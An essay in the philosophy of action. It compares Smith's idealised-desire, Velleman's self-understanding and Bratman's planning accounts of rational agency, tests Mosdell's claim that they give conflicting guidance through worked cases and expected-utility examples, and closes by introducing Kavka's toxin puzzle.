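# Whether theories of rational agency give incompatible guidance, and what that means for formal models of agents

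## Three accounts of what makes an action rational

A theory of rational agency explains what it is to act for a reason and what it is to do so correctly. The subject belongs to the philosophy of action and is closely related to ethics and to decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. Any such theory has a descriptive part, which identifies the states of mind that move people when they act on purpose. It also has a normative part, which sets a standard for whether an action is right or mistaken for a given person in a given situation. The two parts are hard to reconcile because what moves people often differs from what ought to move them.

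The philosophers Michael Smith, J. David Velleman and Michael Bratman each developed an account of what makes an action rational, out of dissatisfaction with a simpler one. On Smith's idealised-desire account, an agent has reason to do what he would want himself to do if he were fully rational. On Velleman's self-understanding account, action aims at making sense to the agent, so the correct action is the one he can best understand himself as doing. On Bratman's planning account, intentions, plans and policies govern rational action, and these must be consistent, coherent and stable over time. In *Representing Ourselves as Rational Agents*, Mosdell (2012) argued that the three accounts conflict in a range of cases, but that people need the capacities central to all three. If he is right, no single theory of instrumental rationality (rationality in pursuing one's ends) can be complete. Whether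 he is right depends on the details of the accounts.

### A desire and a belief

The simple account comes from Donald Davidson. A woman walks to the kitchen because she wants coffee and believes the coffee is there. Her desire for coffee and her belief about how to get it together cause the walk and explain it. They also justify it in the weak sense of showing what counted in its favor from her point of view.

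That sense is too weak for most purposes. If the coffee ran out yesterday, she has a motivating reason for her trip (the psychological state that moves her) but hardly a normative reason, which is a consideration that counts in favour of the action whether or not it moves her. Bernard Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead to it from their "subjective motivational set", meaning everything they already want or care about. Deliberation is sound when it uses true beliefs and correct inferences, so people can have reasons they have not noticed and can lack reasons they think they have. As Mosdell reports, Smith traced Williams's requirement to Hume's scepticism about whether reasoning could bring people who start with different desires to reasons they all share.

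Smith objects that Williams bases reasons on something arbitrary. The desires a person begins with are an accident of temperament and upbringing, and Smith doubts that an accident can determine what anyone ought to do.

Velleman keeps more of Williams's view. He accepts that a reason must engage one of the agent's motives, but denies that this motive must vary from person to person. He also thinks that desire and belief can produce behaviour without the agent really acting. His standard example is the Freudian slip, in which a wish causes someone to say a word. He and Harry Frankfurt also count idly drumming one's fingers as behaviour that has a motive but falls short of action. Ally (2025), in *Action, Reason and Will*, disputes this category, pointing out that skilled driving and tennis also involve little conscious attention and nobody doubts that they are actions.

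Bratman objects that the desire-belief model leaves out intentions, which differ from desires in that they settle what to do. Someone can sensibly want to spend August in Norway and also want to spend it in Greece, but she cannot sensibly intend both. As Ally describes it, Bratman extends the model by adding intention as a mental state and letting intentions bear directly on whether an action is rational.

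### Smith: what a fully rational self would want

Smith published his account in *The Moral Problem* (1994) and revisited it in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), where he explains full rationality as immunity to reasoned criticism. Roughly, an agent is fully rational when a critic could not correct any of their beliefs or desires by argument.

Some of the conditions concern belief. The agent's beliefs about means must be free of error and relevant ignorance, and as coherent as possible. Others concern how beliefs and desires combine. She should want a means in proportion to how much she wants the end and how confident she is that the means will bring it about. Still others concern her intrinsic desires, Smith's term for desires for things in themselves. If vividly imagining a quiet life by the sea would make her want one, she should want one, a condition Smith credits to Williams. Her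 intrinsic desires should also be suitably general and belong to a coherent and unified set. One could argue against the desire of an aunt who wants all her nephews to flourish except the middle one, but who can point to nothing that sets him apart.

Williams could accept nearly all of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* puts both Williams and Smith among the theorists who tie reasons to what an agent would desire in some special circumstance, but they describe that circumstance differently. For Williams, it is faultless deliberation from existing motivations. In 1994 Smith wanted something stronger, because two people might meet every condition above and still want very different things, and what they wanted would then depend on the desires they happened to start with.

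Smith therefore required convergence, meaning that something is desirable in itself only if every possible being whose beliefs and desires are immune to reasoned criticism would want it. He included merely possible beings because agreement among actual people could be an accident. If all actual people wanted only as much pleasure in the world as possible, for example, the moral facts would still be different in a world whose inhabitants all wanted something else. The requirement also implies that if idealised agents would not converge, nobody has any normative reasons at all.

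The remaining step is from "I would want it if I were fully rational" to "I should want it". Smith claims that anyone who believes the first is rationally required to have the desire, because a person's desires should cohere with her beliefs about what is desirable. If she believes that a version of herself with nothing left to correct would want her to see a doctor, but she has no wish to see one, her desires don't match her own view of what is worth wanting. The requirement has what philosophers call wide scope, which means that it governs the combination of belief and desire. She can restore coherence by coming to want the appointment, or by finding grounds to give up the belief about her idealised self. The idealised self serves as an adviser to the actual one, not as an example to copy. Mosdell thinks that Smith still needs to explain why desires should conform to such beliefs. The appeal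 to coherence partly answers this, but it will not persuade someone who sees nothing wrong with being incoherent.

Convergence drew heavier criticism. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, argued that Smith had adequately justified neither the claim that normative reasons require convergence nor the claim that we can have some confidence that it would occur. Mosdell adds that 2,500 years of philosophical argument have not produced it. This is weak evidence about idealised agents, since actual philosophers are not idealised, but it does mean that nobody can yet directly determine what such agents would want.

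Smith has since conceded that his 1994 vindication of desirable states of affairs fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, modelled on Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each examines the other's premises and makes his own views as coherent as he can, but Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. Smith could not say which of them reasoned badly without already knowing what is desirable, which is what convergence was meant to establish.

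His replacement starts from what an agent is. Some kinds of thing have a built-in standard of better and worse. A good parasite, for instance, is one that lives successfully off its host, and we can say this without any moral assumption. Smith holds that agents are such a kind, because to be an agent is to have the capacities to know the world and satisfy one's desires in it, and these capacities can be greater or smaller, robust or dependent on luck. He hopes to start with the idea of an agent who has these capacities in full and derive duties that bind every reflective agent.

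How much Smith's account differs from the other two depends on which version of it is used. Without convergence, the idealised self is a better-informed and more coherent version of the person, and her advice will often match what Velleman or Bratman would recommend. With convergence, or with the duties Smith now hopes to derive, the account can require a person to act against everything he presently cares about.

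### Velleman: doing what makes sense

Velleman asks what distinguishes an action from other behaviour, and bases his standard of correctness on the answer. *Symposium on How We Get Along* (Clark, Schapiro and colleagues, 2014) discusses the version in his 2009 book, which starts from a comparison with belief. A man who daydreams about slaying a dragon represents it as true that he is slaying one, but he does not believe it. Velleman accounts for this by saying that to believe something is to represent it as true with the aim of getting the truth right. A reason for belief then indicates what would make that attempt succeed, as a gold ring on someone's finger indicates that he is married.

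The same account applies to action. Crying can be a mere outpouring, but a person can also indulge in a good cry, wailing or reaching for the tissues, guided by her idea of what crying is. Only the second is an action, because she is fitting what she does to her idea of what she is doing. In general, to act is to behave with the aim of doing what makes sense. Philosophers call this a constitutive aim, one that behaviour must have to count as action. Reasons for acting indicate what would make sense, and the correct action is the one that makes the most sense.

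Behaviour "makes sense" to an agent, in the narrow sense used here, when he can explain it in everyday psychological terms, by tracing it to his motives, habits and traits. It need not be sensible or appropriate. A man's short temper can therefore make his action intelligible, just as his love for his children can.

Velleman holds that self-understanding shapes how people pursue other ends without replacing those ends. He compares it with efficiency, which nobody can pursue alone because there has to be something else one is trying to do efficiently. A person who shuts a door efficiently still does it to keep warm, and the same is true of a person who seeks self-understanding in shutting it.

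Mosdell quotes Velleman's earlier books on how an intention forms. Suppose a man has several things he might do this evening and some motive for each. He also has a standing inclination to be in conscious control of what he does next. At first this inclination holds him back, because he does not yet know what he is going to do. Then he accepts that he is going to phone his sister. Phoning is now the act he would understand, and doing something else would puzzle him, so the inclination adds to his existing motive for phoning. He phones, and what he accepted turns out true. Velleman describes this kind of acceptance as "a self-fulfilling belief adopted out of a desire for its fulfillment", and holds that it amounts to a full intention.

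The belief cannot create a motive where there is none. If the man had no wish to speak to his sister, he would not find the call intelligible, and he would have no good basis for expecting to make it. If he has competing motives, though, what he expects of himself can determine which one he acts on. Mosdell gives the example of someone who believes he is the kind of person who prefers to stay home on Friday nights with a computer game. When he thinks about what to do on Friday, that belief helps lead him to stay home.

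Velleman believes he can answer Smith's worry about arbitrariness without Smith's convergence, because every agent has the motive of self-understanding. A creature without that motive would not be an agent, so it would have no reasons to ignore. David Enoch objects that this leaves open why anyone should care about being an agent rather than a "shmagent", a creature that does everything agents do except aim at making sense. Phil Clark grants Velleman the whole theory of reasons and still finds a gap. Everyone who searches for something wants to find it, but it does not follow that all searchers want to find the same thing. Similarly, all agents might aim to make sense, while what makes sense for each could depend entirely on desires that agent merely happens to have. If Clark is right, two people in the same predicament can have opposite reasons on Velleman's view, much as they can on Williams's.

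### Bratman: plans and the policies behind them

Bratman's *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) begins from three features of ordinary adult life: people reflect on their motives, they form plans and policies in advance, and they see themselves as persisting through time, with projects that they begin, develop and complete. They also have limited time and attention. A person who constantly reconsidered every decision would finish very little, and others couldn't rely on her.

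Plans are the remedy, and *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman, 2017) describes what they do. A traveller's plan to visit a friend in Lyon next month settles whether she will go, so she need not keep asking. The plan is partial, so she still has to work out how to carry it out, such as by booking a train and boarding her cat. It also filters her options by ruling out an invitation to speak in Oslo that weekend, unless she reopens the plan.

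Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, names three norms that go with this way of living: consistency, means-end coherence and stability over time. Consistency requires that a person could carry out all her plans together if her beliefs about the world are true. If she intends an end and believes that she must now settle on a certain means to reach it, means-end coherence requires her to intend the means or give up the end. Stability requires her not to drop a plan for no reason. Someone who plans rationally also supposes that, when the time comes, it will be rationally permissible for her to do what she has planned.

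Bratman's critics, including Niko Kolodny, ask why anyone should obey these norms when breaking one would do no harm, and they suspect a fetish for "psychic tidiness". Bratman accepts that the general usefulness of planning cannot fully answer them, since a generally useful habit may be useless on a particular occasion. He also answers that the norms track the conditions under which a person governs her own life, both at a moment and over time. Self-governance at a moment means that a coherent practical standpoint guides what she does. If she intends two things that cannot both happen, she has no clear standpoint. Self-governance over time also requires her choices to connect from one time to the next as the stages of a plan do.

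The result is a mild conservatism about plans. Bratman considers a student who plans to earn a law degree and specialise in criminal law. If she learns something that gives her conclusive reason to switch to tort law, sticking to criminal law would be stubborn. But if she could have kept to criminal law while still governing herself at each moment, switching somewhat reduces her self-governance over time, even though she keeps her larger plan to earn the degree. Not every way of reaching a goal counts as self-governance, either. Ulysses has himself tied to the mast and sails safely past the sirens, but he is not governing himself while they sing.

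So far the account covers how plans fit together but little about which ends to have. To address this, Bratman adds self-governing policies, which are standing commitments about which desires to treat as reasons when deliberating. A man who often feels the urge to get even, for example, may have a policy of giving that urge no weight, however strong it is. On the view Mosdell draws from Bratman's 2007 essays, a desire justifies action when such a policy supports treating it as a reason and the agent is satisfied with the policy, meaning that none of the agent's other self-governing policies challenges it.

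Policies are only more attitudes in the same head, but Bratman explains their authority by the way they tie a person's thought and action at one time to her thought and action at another. On a broadly Lockean view of personal identity, such ties help to make her the same person throughout. Attitudes that create these ties, he argues, have a claim to speak for her. He does not appeal to an inner self that directs the attitudes.

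Smith's charge of arbitrariness applies here too. The three norms allow a consistent and stable set of policies, none of which challenges another, to organise a life around either greed or generosity.

### A Friday evening at home

These differences usually don't show. Suppose a translator has a manuscript due on Saturday morning, and on Tuesday she decides to keep Friday evening free to finish it. On Friday a colleague invites her for a drink, and she would enjoy going.

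Smith would have her consider what she would want herself to do if she were fully informed and her desires were coherent. She cares much more about the work and the client relying on her than about one drink. Nothing suggests that better information or more coherent desires would change this, so she has reason to stay in, and if she recognizes this, she ought to want to stay in.

On Velleman's account, she looks for the action she can best understand. She knows she is conscientious and proud of never having missed a deadline, so an evening at her desk needs no further explanation, while an evening in a bar would leave her wondering why she was there. She concludes that she will stay in, and that conclusion gives her a further motive to do so, which she acts on.

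Bratman would point to the decision she made on Tuesday. She intends to deliver the manuscript, believes she must work tonight to do it, and has learned nothing since Tuesday that gives her reason to reconsider. Going out would conflict with her plan. She also has a policy, with which she is content, of giving promises to clients more weight than passing invitations.

The three accounts often recommend the same action because people tend to plan for what they value, act in character when they follow their plans, and want on reflection roughly what they wanted before. The accounts can give different guidance only when one of these tendencies fails.

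Decision theorists would treat the evening differently. They assign each possible outcome a number, its utility, which measures how desirable the agent finds it, and they weight each utility by the outcome's probability. The sum is the expected utility (EU) of the option:

EU = p₁ × u(outcome 1) + p₂ × u(outcome 2) + …

Suppose the translator has a 90 per cent chance of finishing on time if she stays in. Staying in is worth 8 to her if she finishes on time and 0 if she is late, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2. If she goes out for a drink, her chance of finishing on time falls to 50 per cent. Going out is worth 10 if she finishes on time and 2 if she is late, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, and she should stay in. If going out and finishing on time were worth 13 instead of 10, the expected utility of going out would be 7.5, and she should go out.

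The numbers are less arbitrary than they look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to obtain them from choices between lotteries. Someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Set Cardiff at 1 and Amsterdam at 0, and offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that yields Cardiff or else Amsterdam. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, the lottery has an expected utility of ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = ¾, and so Bangkok is worth ¾ to her. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that this procedure works for anyone whose preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms. One of them, continuity, guarantees that some lottery between the best and the worst option will match the middle one, as in the Bangkok case. The other three are these:

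- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then she finds C at least as good as A.
- Independence: if she finds B at least as good as A, she still does so when each is mixed with the same chance of some third option.

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. If someone prefers A to C but finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, she will trade A for B and B for C, then pay a little to get A back, ending with what she started with but less money. Fewer philosophers defend completeness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, many philosophers think that rationality constrains the judgements a person makes but does not require her to make one about every pair of options.

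Independence is more contested in practice. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But many of the same people prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so under the independence axiom the preference should not flip.

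Expected utility theory is designed to take the agent's desires as given and test only whether her attitudes cohere. That makes it easy to combine with Smith's account. Smith himself suggests that a person with limited information has subjective reason to do whatever comes out best when the desirability of each outcome is weighted by how strongly she expects it. Velleman's and Bratman's central ideas have no obvious place in the formula. The formula has no term for whether the translator would understand herself in going out, or for her having decided on Tuesday, unless one writes them into the description of the outcomes.

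### What counts as incompatible guidance

Two accounts give incompatible guidance when, for the same agent in the same situation, one requires an action that the other forbids. In this strong form of conflict, whatever the agent does will be wrong on one of the accounts. The conflict is weaker if one account requires an action and the other merely permits an alternative, because the agent can satisfy both by doing what the stricter one requires. Mosdell does not separate the two forms. He calls the accounts normatively incompatible on the ground that what an agent should do on one view will not necessarily carry over to the others, which is true of both weak and strong conflicts.

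Some conflicts between the accounts are more likely to be strong than others because the accounts differ in structure. Smith's standard picks out the option the idealised self would most want, and Velleman's picks out the one that makes most sense. On both accounts, every other option falls short. Bratman's norms of consistency and coherence mainly rule out options that clash with existing plans and leave the rest open, and even a clash may be resolved by revising the plan. Planning norms can therefore fail to support an action without forbidding it.

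"The same situation" has to include the same information. Suppose the translator's client has extended the deadline by a week, but she hasn't read the message. A fully informed adviser would tell her to go for the drink, while her plans and self-understanding, which depend on what she believes, still favour staying at her desk. This disagreement comes from the missing information rather than from the theories. Smith too would say that, given what she knows, she has subjective reason to stay in, and the disagreement ends when she reads her email.

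## The life jacket, the bungee jump and the place at graduate school

Mosdell uses three invented cases to support his claim that the accounts conflict. In each, one account is supposed to conflict with the other two. He needs the conflicts to be real because he later argues that nobody can merge the accounts into one.

### Three cases and nine verdicts

Mary is a thoroughly selfish woman whose policy is to act only when it advances her own ambitions. Her plane is about to make an emergency landing in a river, and the crew has told everyone to put on a life jacket. The woman next to her has no jacket and says she can't swim. Mary swims very well. Mosdell takes Smith's account to require Mary to give the woman her jacket, on the assumption that a fully rational agent would do so. Velleman's and Bratman's accounts both forbid it. On Velleman's, a selfish woman could not make sense of herself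 giving her jacket away. On Bratman's, the gift would conflict with her selfishness, which is the attitude that organises her life over time.

In the next case, a man stays away from heights, doesn't speed, doesn't ski and never cycles without a helmet. While travelling in Zimbabwe, he watches a friend bungee jump over the Zambezi. Someone offers him a turn and he refuses. Then he examines himself more closely and finds that he does want to do something risky, just this once. On Mosdell's reading of Velleman, he should jump, because jumping is now the only way to make himself intelligible to himself. Smith's account has difficulty showing that he should, because nobody could derive such a risky wish from desires that enough other people share. Bratman's account cannot justify the jump, because jumping clashes with the policies that have organised the man's life so far.

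Joy has always valued learning and has a policy of learning as much as she can. She plans to become a professional philosopher, and a graduate school has just accepted her. She also knows that governments are cutting university funding, that there are more qualified philosophers than jobs, and that she would be poor for years. She doesn't want to be poor, struggle to find work or have an insecure job. Mosdell argues that Bratman's account gives her good reason to go, because carrying on with her plans is part of remaining the person she is. Smith's account can hardly support going, because few people want to enter a field with such poor prospects. If Joy realises on deep reflection that she does not want poverty and insecurity, Velleman's account cannot support going either, and going would estrange her from herself.

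| Case | Smith | Velleman | Bratman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary gives up her life jacket | She should, if a fully rational agent would | She should not | She should not |
| The cautious man jumps | The account can hardly show that he should | He should | The account cannot show that he should |
| Joy goes to graduate school | The account can hardly show that she should | The account cannot show that she should | She has good reason to |

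In four of the nine verdicts, Mosdell concludes only that an account cannot show that someone should do something, which is different from showing that they should not. He later writes as if each case had one account in favour of an action and two against it, but only Mary's case contains a plain "should not". Even if he is right about every verdict, the other two cases show at most that one account supports an action and the others fail to support it.

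### Whether a rational Mary would want to help

Mosdell concedes in a note that only intuition supports his use of Smith in Mary's case, because Smith gives no substantive account of what fully rational agents want. Without such an account, Smith's test could easily favour keeping the jacket. Correcting every factual error in Mary's beliefs and making her desires as coherent as possible may just leave her a well-informed, coherent egoist. Smith has given up his 1994 argument that convergence would rule out such an egoist, so Mosdell needs another argument that being rational includes a desire to help others.

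In *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, Smith (2013) holds that two capacities make someone an agent: the capacity to know the world and the capacity to satisfy her desires. An ideal agent has them so robustly that she would exercise them in a wide range of circumstances, including ones in which she wanted different things. Hume put no limit on what a rational agent may want for its own sake, and Smith thinks the two capacities conflict as a result. Suppose a woman wants, for its own sake, to believe that her brother is honest. To be sure of satisfying that desire, she must believe it whether or not it is true, so she cannot also let her belief depend on whether it is true, as she must to be sure of knowing the truth about him.

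A follower of Hume could accept the conflict and grade agents separately on what they know and on how well they get what they want. Smith replies that we should accept this divided ideal only if nothing would unify it, and he thinks a further desire would. If the woman also wants not to interfere with her own capacity for knowledge, and this desire overrides her wish to think well of her brother, she will follow the evidence. Smith can think of no other state of mind that would work as well, so he concludes that having this desire is part of being an ideal agent.

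Smith then extends the desire to the agent's later self. Someone who arranges to deceive herself tomorrow is no better an agent than someone who deceives herself today, so an ideal agent must also protect her later capacity for knowledge. She must protect her later capacity to satisfy her desires as well, since a person who lays traps to frustrate whatever she may want next year also falls short. Besides not interfering with her later self, she must do what she can now to make sure she will still have these capacities. Finally, Smith extends the desire to other people. An agent directly controls what she believes and wants now, but not what she will believe and want next year, and in this respect her later self is in the same position as a stranger. Smith thinks it would be arbitrary to protect one and ignore the other. Every ideal agent therefore wants to help people who depend on her, by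 doing what she can to ensure that they have these capacities, and wants not to interfere when people use them.

Smith derives much of ordinary morality from these two desires. Suppose a man promises to meet a friend at the cinema, then stays at home because he doesn't feel like going. He has given her a false belief, knowing that she would act on it and lose the chance to spend the evening on something else she wanted. He has interfered with both her knowledge and her pursuit of what she wants. Mary's case calls for help, because the woman beside her will have no capacities left to exercise if she drowns, and whether she drowns depends largely on Mary.

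Smith has changed his mind about how much these desires weigh. In 2013 he held that they dominate everything else an ideal agent happens to want. In his 2024 paper, the ideal agent balances her desires against one another, and Smith admits that his argument leaves their weights extremely vague. That vagueness matters little in Mary's case. Suppose, with invented figures, that she has a 98 per cent chance of surviving with the jacket and 95 per cent without it, while her neighbour has a 90 per cent chance with it and 20 per cent without it. If Mary keeps the jacket, the expected number of survivors is 0.98 + 0.20 = 1.18. If she gives it up, the number is 0.95 + 0.90 = 1.85. An ideal Mary who cared at all seriously about helping would want the actual Mary to lower her own chance of survival by 3 percentage points to raise her neighbour's by 70.

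It is much less certain that an ideal Mary must care about helping, because the step from one's later self to strangers is the weakest in the 2013 argument. Smith started from a conflict within a single mind. A stranger's drowning causes no such conflict in Mary's mind, so the argument that she must care depends on comparing the stranger to her later self. Mary can reply that her later self, unlike the stranger, will remember what she does today and carry on her projects. Smith would have to show that direct control matters here and that such ties, on which Bratman's view of personal identity relies, do not.

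Smith's 2024 paper instead compares conceptions of the ideal agent by how securely such an agent would do what she has most reason to do. On the Humean conception, ideal agents need only be informed, coherent and self-controlled. Such an agent could still fail because her later desires opposed her earlier ones, or because other people interfered. She would be safe from others only if they happened to want compatible things, or were too weak or too far away to stop her. She is more secure if everyone has reason to help and not to interfere, whatever they happen to want, because then even someone who lacked the right desires could recognise the reason and restrain himself. Smith therefore prefers a conception on which ideal agents desire to help and not to interfere. He claims only that it improves on the Humean one, and leaves open whether there is a better one.

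This argument explains why Mary would benefit from living among helpful people, but it does less to show that anything is wrong with her. Her success depends on other people's goodwill towards her rather than on hers towards them, and a selfish passenger could agree that everyone else ought to be helpful. Smith addresses this by stipulating that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, but an egoist has no obvious reason to accept being judged by that standard.

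David Enoch's shmagent objection to Velleman also bears on Smith. In *Constitutivism on rabbits hats and holy grails*, Enoch calls the hope of deriving reasons from the nature of agency natural and attractive, because doing so would explain reasons without anything metaphysically mysterious. He still counts his objection among those that any such theory faces, but notes that Smith's version, if Smith is right, is better placed to respond than earlier ones.

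Smith's later work thus replaces Mosdell's assumption with an argument, though a disputed one. If it succeeds, Smith's account and Velleman's conflict in the strong sense. Mary has no motive for giving up the jacket, and on Velleman's view, expecting to do something cannot create a motive where there is none. Keeping the jacket is the act she can best understand. (We have to suppose that she isn't hoping for a reward or worrying about what the newspapers will write, since either would make the gift intelligible and would also fit her selfish policy.)

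Reading her email resolved the disagreement about the translator, but more information would not resolve this one, because Mary already knows everything relevant about the river, the jacket and the woman beside her. According to Smith, sound reasoning would give her a desire to help, which she lacks, and people who could follow such reasoning but don't are at fault. If Mary did follow it and came to want to help, handing over the jacket would make sense to her and Velleman's account could support it, so the two accounts conflict only while she lacks that desire.

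The conflict with Bratman is weaker. Mary cannot coherently keep her policy of pure selfishness while giving away her jacket for nothing, but she can give up both the policy and the jacket. She would then do what Smith's account requires without breaking the norms of consistency and coherence. Bratman's stability norm does count against dropping a policy for no reason, and as Mary sees things, her neighbour's danger is no reason. Still, his conservatism about plans is mild. A sudden change of heart might reduce Mary's self-governance over time, but that does not amount to a prohibition on generosity.

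### Whether the cautious man should jump

Mosdell misapplies Smith in this case by testing the wish to jump by whether it can be derived from the desires of a large enough group of people. He bases this test on a passage he quotes from *The Moral Problem*, where Smith recommends that people who want to justify their desires systematically should start from widely shared ones, since nobody has special insight that would entitle them to favour their own. Smith is advising people where to begin an inquiry. His standard is what an idealised version of the man would want him to do, and a poll of other people's attitudes to bungee jumping would not establish that.

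Smith no longer applies his 1994 convergence requirement, which might seem to make other people relevant again, to reasons that are not moral. He now says that once people have met the demands of helping and not interfering, they may decide how to live on the basis of whatever desires they have, and that he was wrong to require more. Overton (1996) had taken much the same view when reviewing an article in which Smith defended the requirement. He asked why a person couldn't have some reasons that were simply his own. He saw nothing in the process of revising one's desires that would have to remove every arbitrary one, and he doubted that anyone wants to have the same desires as everybody else.

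On this version of the account, the man's wish can give him a reason to jump even if hardly anyone shares it. It must survive an accurate and vivid idea of what the jump would be like, and it must outweigh what counts against it. Say that satisfying the wish is worth t to him, that the terror costs him f, and that he thinks there is a probability q of a fatal accident, which would cost him L. Ignoring anything else he cares about, he has subjective reason to jump when

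t > f + q × L.

His history of caution suggests that f and L are large, but we can't tell from it whether t is larger still, so the description of the case leaves Smith's verdict open.

Velleman's verdict is also less clear than Mosdell makes it. The man has learned something new about himself, but he still knows that he is cautious. If he walks away from the platform, he can explain this by the same caution that explains the helmet, the slow driving and the holidays without skiing. If he jumps, he has to explain it by a single wish that he discovered a few minutes ago. Caution explains his behaviour rather better than the wish does. But a man might understand very well why years of playing safe should end in a desire to be reckless for an afternoon, and a jump would then fit into his story as an exception that his caution provoked.

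Mosdell appears to treat the newly found wish as more the man's own than the old habits, because the man had to look deeper to find it. But Velleman asks what the man can best explain, and a motive does not explain behaviour better because it was hard to notice. Mosdell also points out that Velleman does not consider a "self" essential to agency. On Velleman's view, then, the jump does not express a deeper self. The man has several motives, and he has known about some of them for longer than others.

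Velleman's account may even leave both options open. The man has some motive to jump and some to stay on the ground. If he concluded that he would do one of them, that would add to his motive for doing it, as with the man who phones his sister. Unless his motives already clearly favour one option, which one makes more sense depends partly on what he decides.

For Bratman, it matters whether the man has a policy. Mosdell introduces him as someone with a tendency to avoid risk and a list of preferences, and only later calls these preferences policies. A preference does not settle what to do in the way an intention does, so a man who merely dislikes heights does not violate a planning norm by jumping off a bridge. Mosdell's man also had no plan to stay on the ground that day. He went along without intending to jump, which is not the same as intending not to jump.

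Suppose he does have a policy. If it is to avoid serious risks as a rule, one jump is compatible with it, just as a man who generally eats at home can go to a restaurant on his birthday. If the policy is never to take such a risk, he can't consistently jump without reconsidering it. But the stability norm forbids only reconsideration without a reason, and learning that he has wanted for years to do something reckless could be such a reason. So Bratman's norms don't obviously forbid a single exception, or even a lasting change of policy.

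A strict policy would also affect what Velleman's account recommends, because an agent's policies are among the things he knows about himself. Someone who has sworn never to take such risks, and still endorses that vow, would find it hard to make sense of himself standing on the edge of the platform. Strengthening Bratman's case against the jump therefore weakens Velleman's case for it. At most, the accounts conflict weakly. If jumping really is the most intelligible option, Velleman's account requires it and the other two may merely allow it, so the man can jump without violating any of them.

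### What Joy's ideal self would want for her

Mosdell again treats Smith's test as a matter of widely shared aims, but the test depends on what Joy's own ideal self would advise. Smith made the ideal self an adviser rather than a model to imitate because actual people have limitations that ideal ones lack. As Overton explains, a calm version of me can do things in a crisis that I am too tense to do, so I should ask him what to do given my nerves, not just copy him.

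Smith gives the example of someone who cares only about having as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. Eating an apple now would bring him more pleasure in the long run than eating a chocolate, so an ideally rational version of him would eat the apple. The actual person finds the chocolate so tempting that he could resist it only by causing himself pain. Whether he has most reason to eat the apple depends on how much pain that would take. If the pain would outweigh the apple's long-run benefit, his ideal self would prefer him to eat the chocolate.

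Some philosophers prefer the model of imitation. Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, argues that this model can easily accommodate Smith's criticisms, and that reasons that depend on advice lose the link to the agent's own motivation that the theory was meant to capture. Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, defends the adviser against such objections. She thinks the adviser is so involved in the actual agent's psychology that the model can explain only reasons linked to that agent's motivation. Neither side would decide Joy's case by counting how many people want to study philosophy.

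Joy's adviser would start from the facts that Joy loves learning and would hate being poor. The adviser would know how the job market will turn out and could vividly imagine both a seminar room and an overdue rent bill. If the years of study would mean more to Joy than the hardship, the adviser would want her to go even if she never found a permanent post. If a decade of insecurity would leave her too worried to think about philosophy, the adviser would want her to do something else. Smith's later theory adds that every agent has reason to keep their future self able to learn things and get what they want. Graduate school might help Joy learn while reducing her means of getting other things she wants. We would need more facts about Joy to reach a verdict.

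Mosdell, applying Velleman's account, concludes too quickly from Joy's dislike of poverty that going to graduate school would be an act of estrangement. Almost nobody wants to be poor, yet people knowingly become poets, missionaries and philosophers. They dislike one consequence of what they are doing, but they can still understand why they are doing it. Joy can explain going very well, because she has loved learning all her life and is willing to give up some comfort for it. She might find it harder to understand turning the place down. On the facts given, Velleman's account probably favours going, as Bratman's does.

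If Joy discovered that she no longer cared about philosophy and had kept up her plans from habit, she would find going to graduate school hard to understand, which is the result Mosdell wants. But the discovery would also give her a reason to reconsider her plan, and Bratman's account does not bind her to a plan that no longer has a point for her.

Planning norms do not simply require Joy to go to graduate school, even as Mosdell describes her. She intends to become a professional philosopher, and we can assume she believes that this requires graduate school and that she must settle on going now. Means-end coherence then requires her either to intend to go or to give up the end. The stability norm favours going if she knew about the job market when she made her plan and nothing has changed since. If the funding cuts are news to her, they may give her good reason to choose another career.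 Mosdell claims only that Bratman's account gives Joy justifying reasons to go, which is compatible with her being free to decline after a reasoned change of plan.

A conflict between Smith and Bratman could still arise. Suppose Joy has all the relevant information and still wants to be a philosopher, but her ideal self, whose desires are more coherent, would most want her to take a secure job. Smith's account would require her to decline the place, while her existing plan would favour accepting it. As in Mary's case, this would be a weak conflict, because Joy could decline the place and abandon her plan without violating means-end coherence. If she came to believe that a better-reasoning version of herself would want her to decline, she would have a reason to reconsider her plan, and even a stubborn planner could accept that reason.

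## The toxin puzzle

The cautious man and Joy were hard to advise because Mosdell says so little about what they want. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) devised a case in which the agent's desires are clear and the difficulty has another source. A billionaire shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner, which she trusts completely, will detect whether she intends to. If she has the intention, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning, hours before she is due to drink, and she will then be free to change her mind.

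At first she thinks she can intend at midnight to drink the toxin, then collect the money and pour the toxin away. But if she plans to pour it away, she doesn't intend to drink it. The contract bars her from hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention, hiring a hitman to shoot her if she fails to drink, or signing a pledge to give everything she owns to a political party she detests unless she drinks. A promise to herself would help only if she were someone who never lets herself off such promises, and Kavka stipulates that she isn't. As midnight approaches, she can only grit her teeth and mutter that she will drink the toxin.

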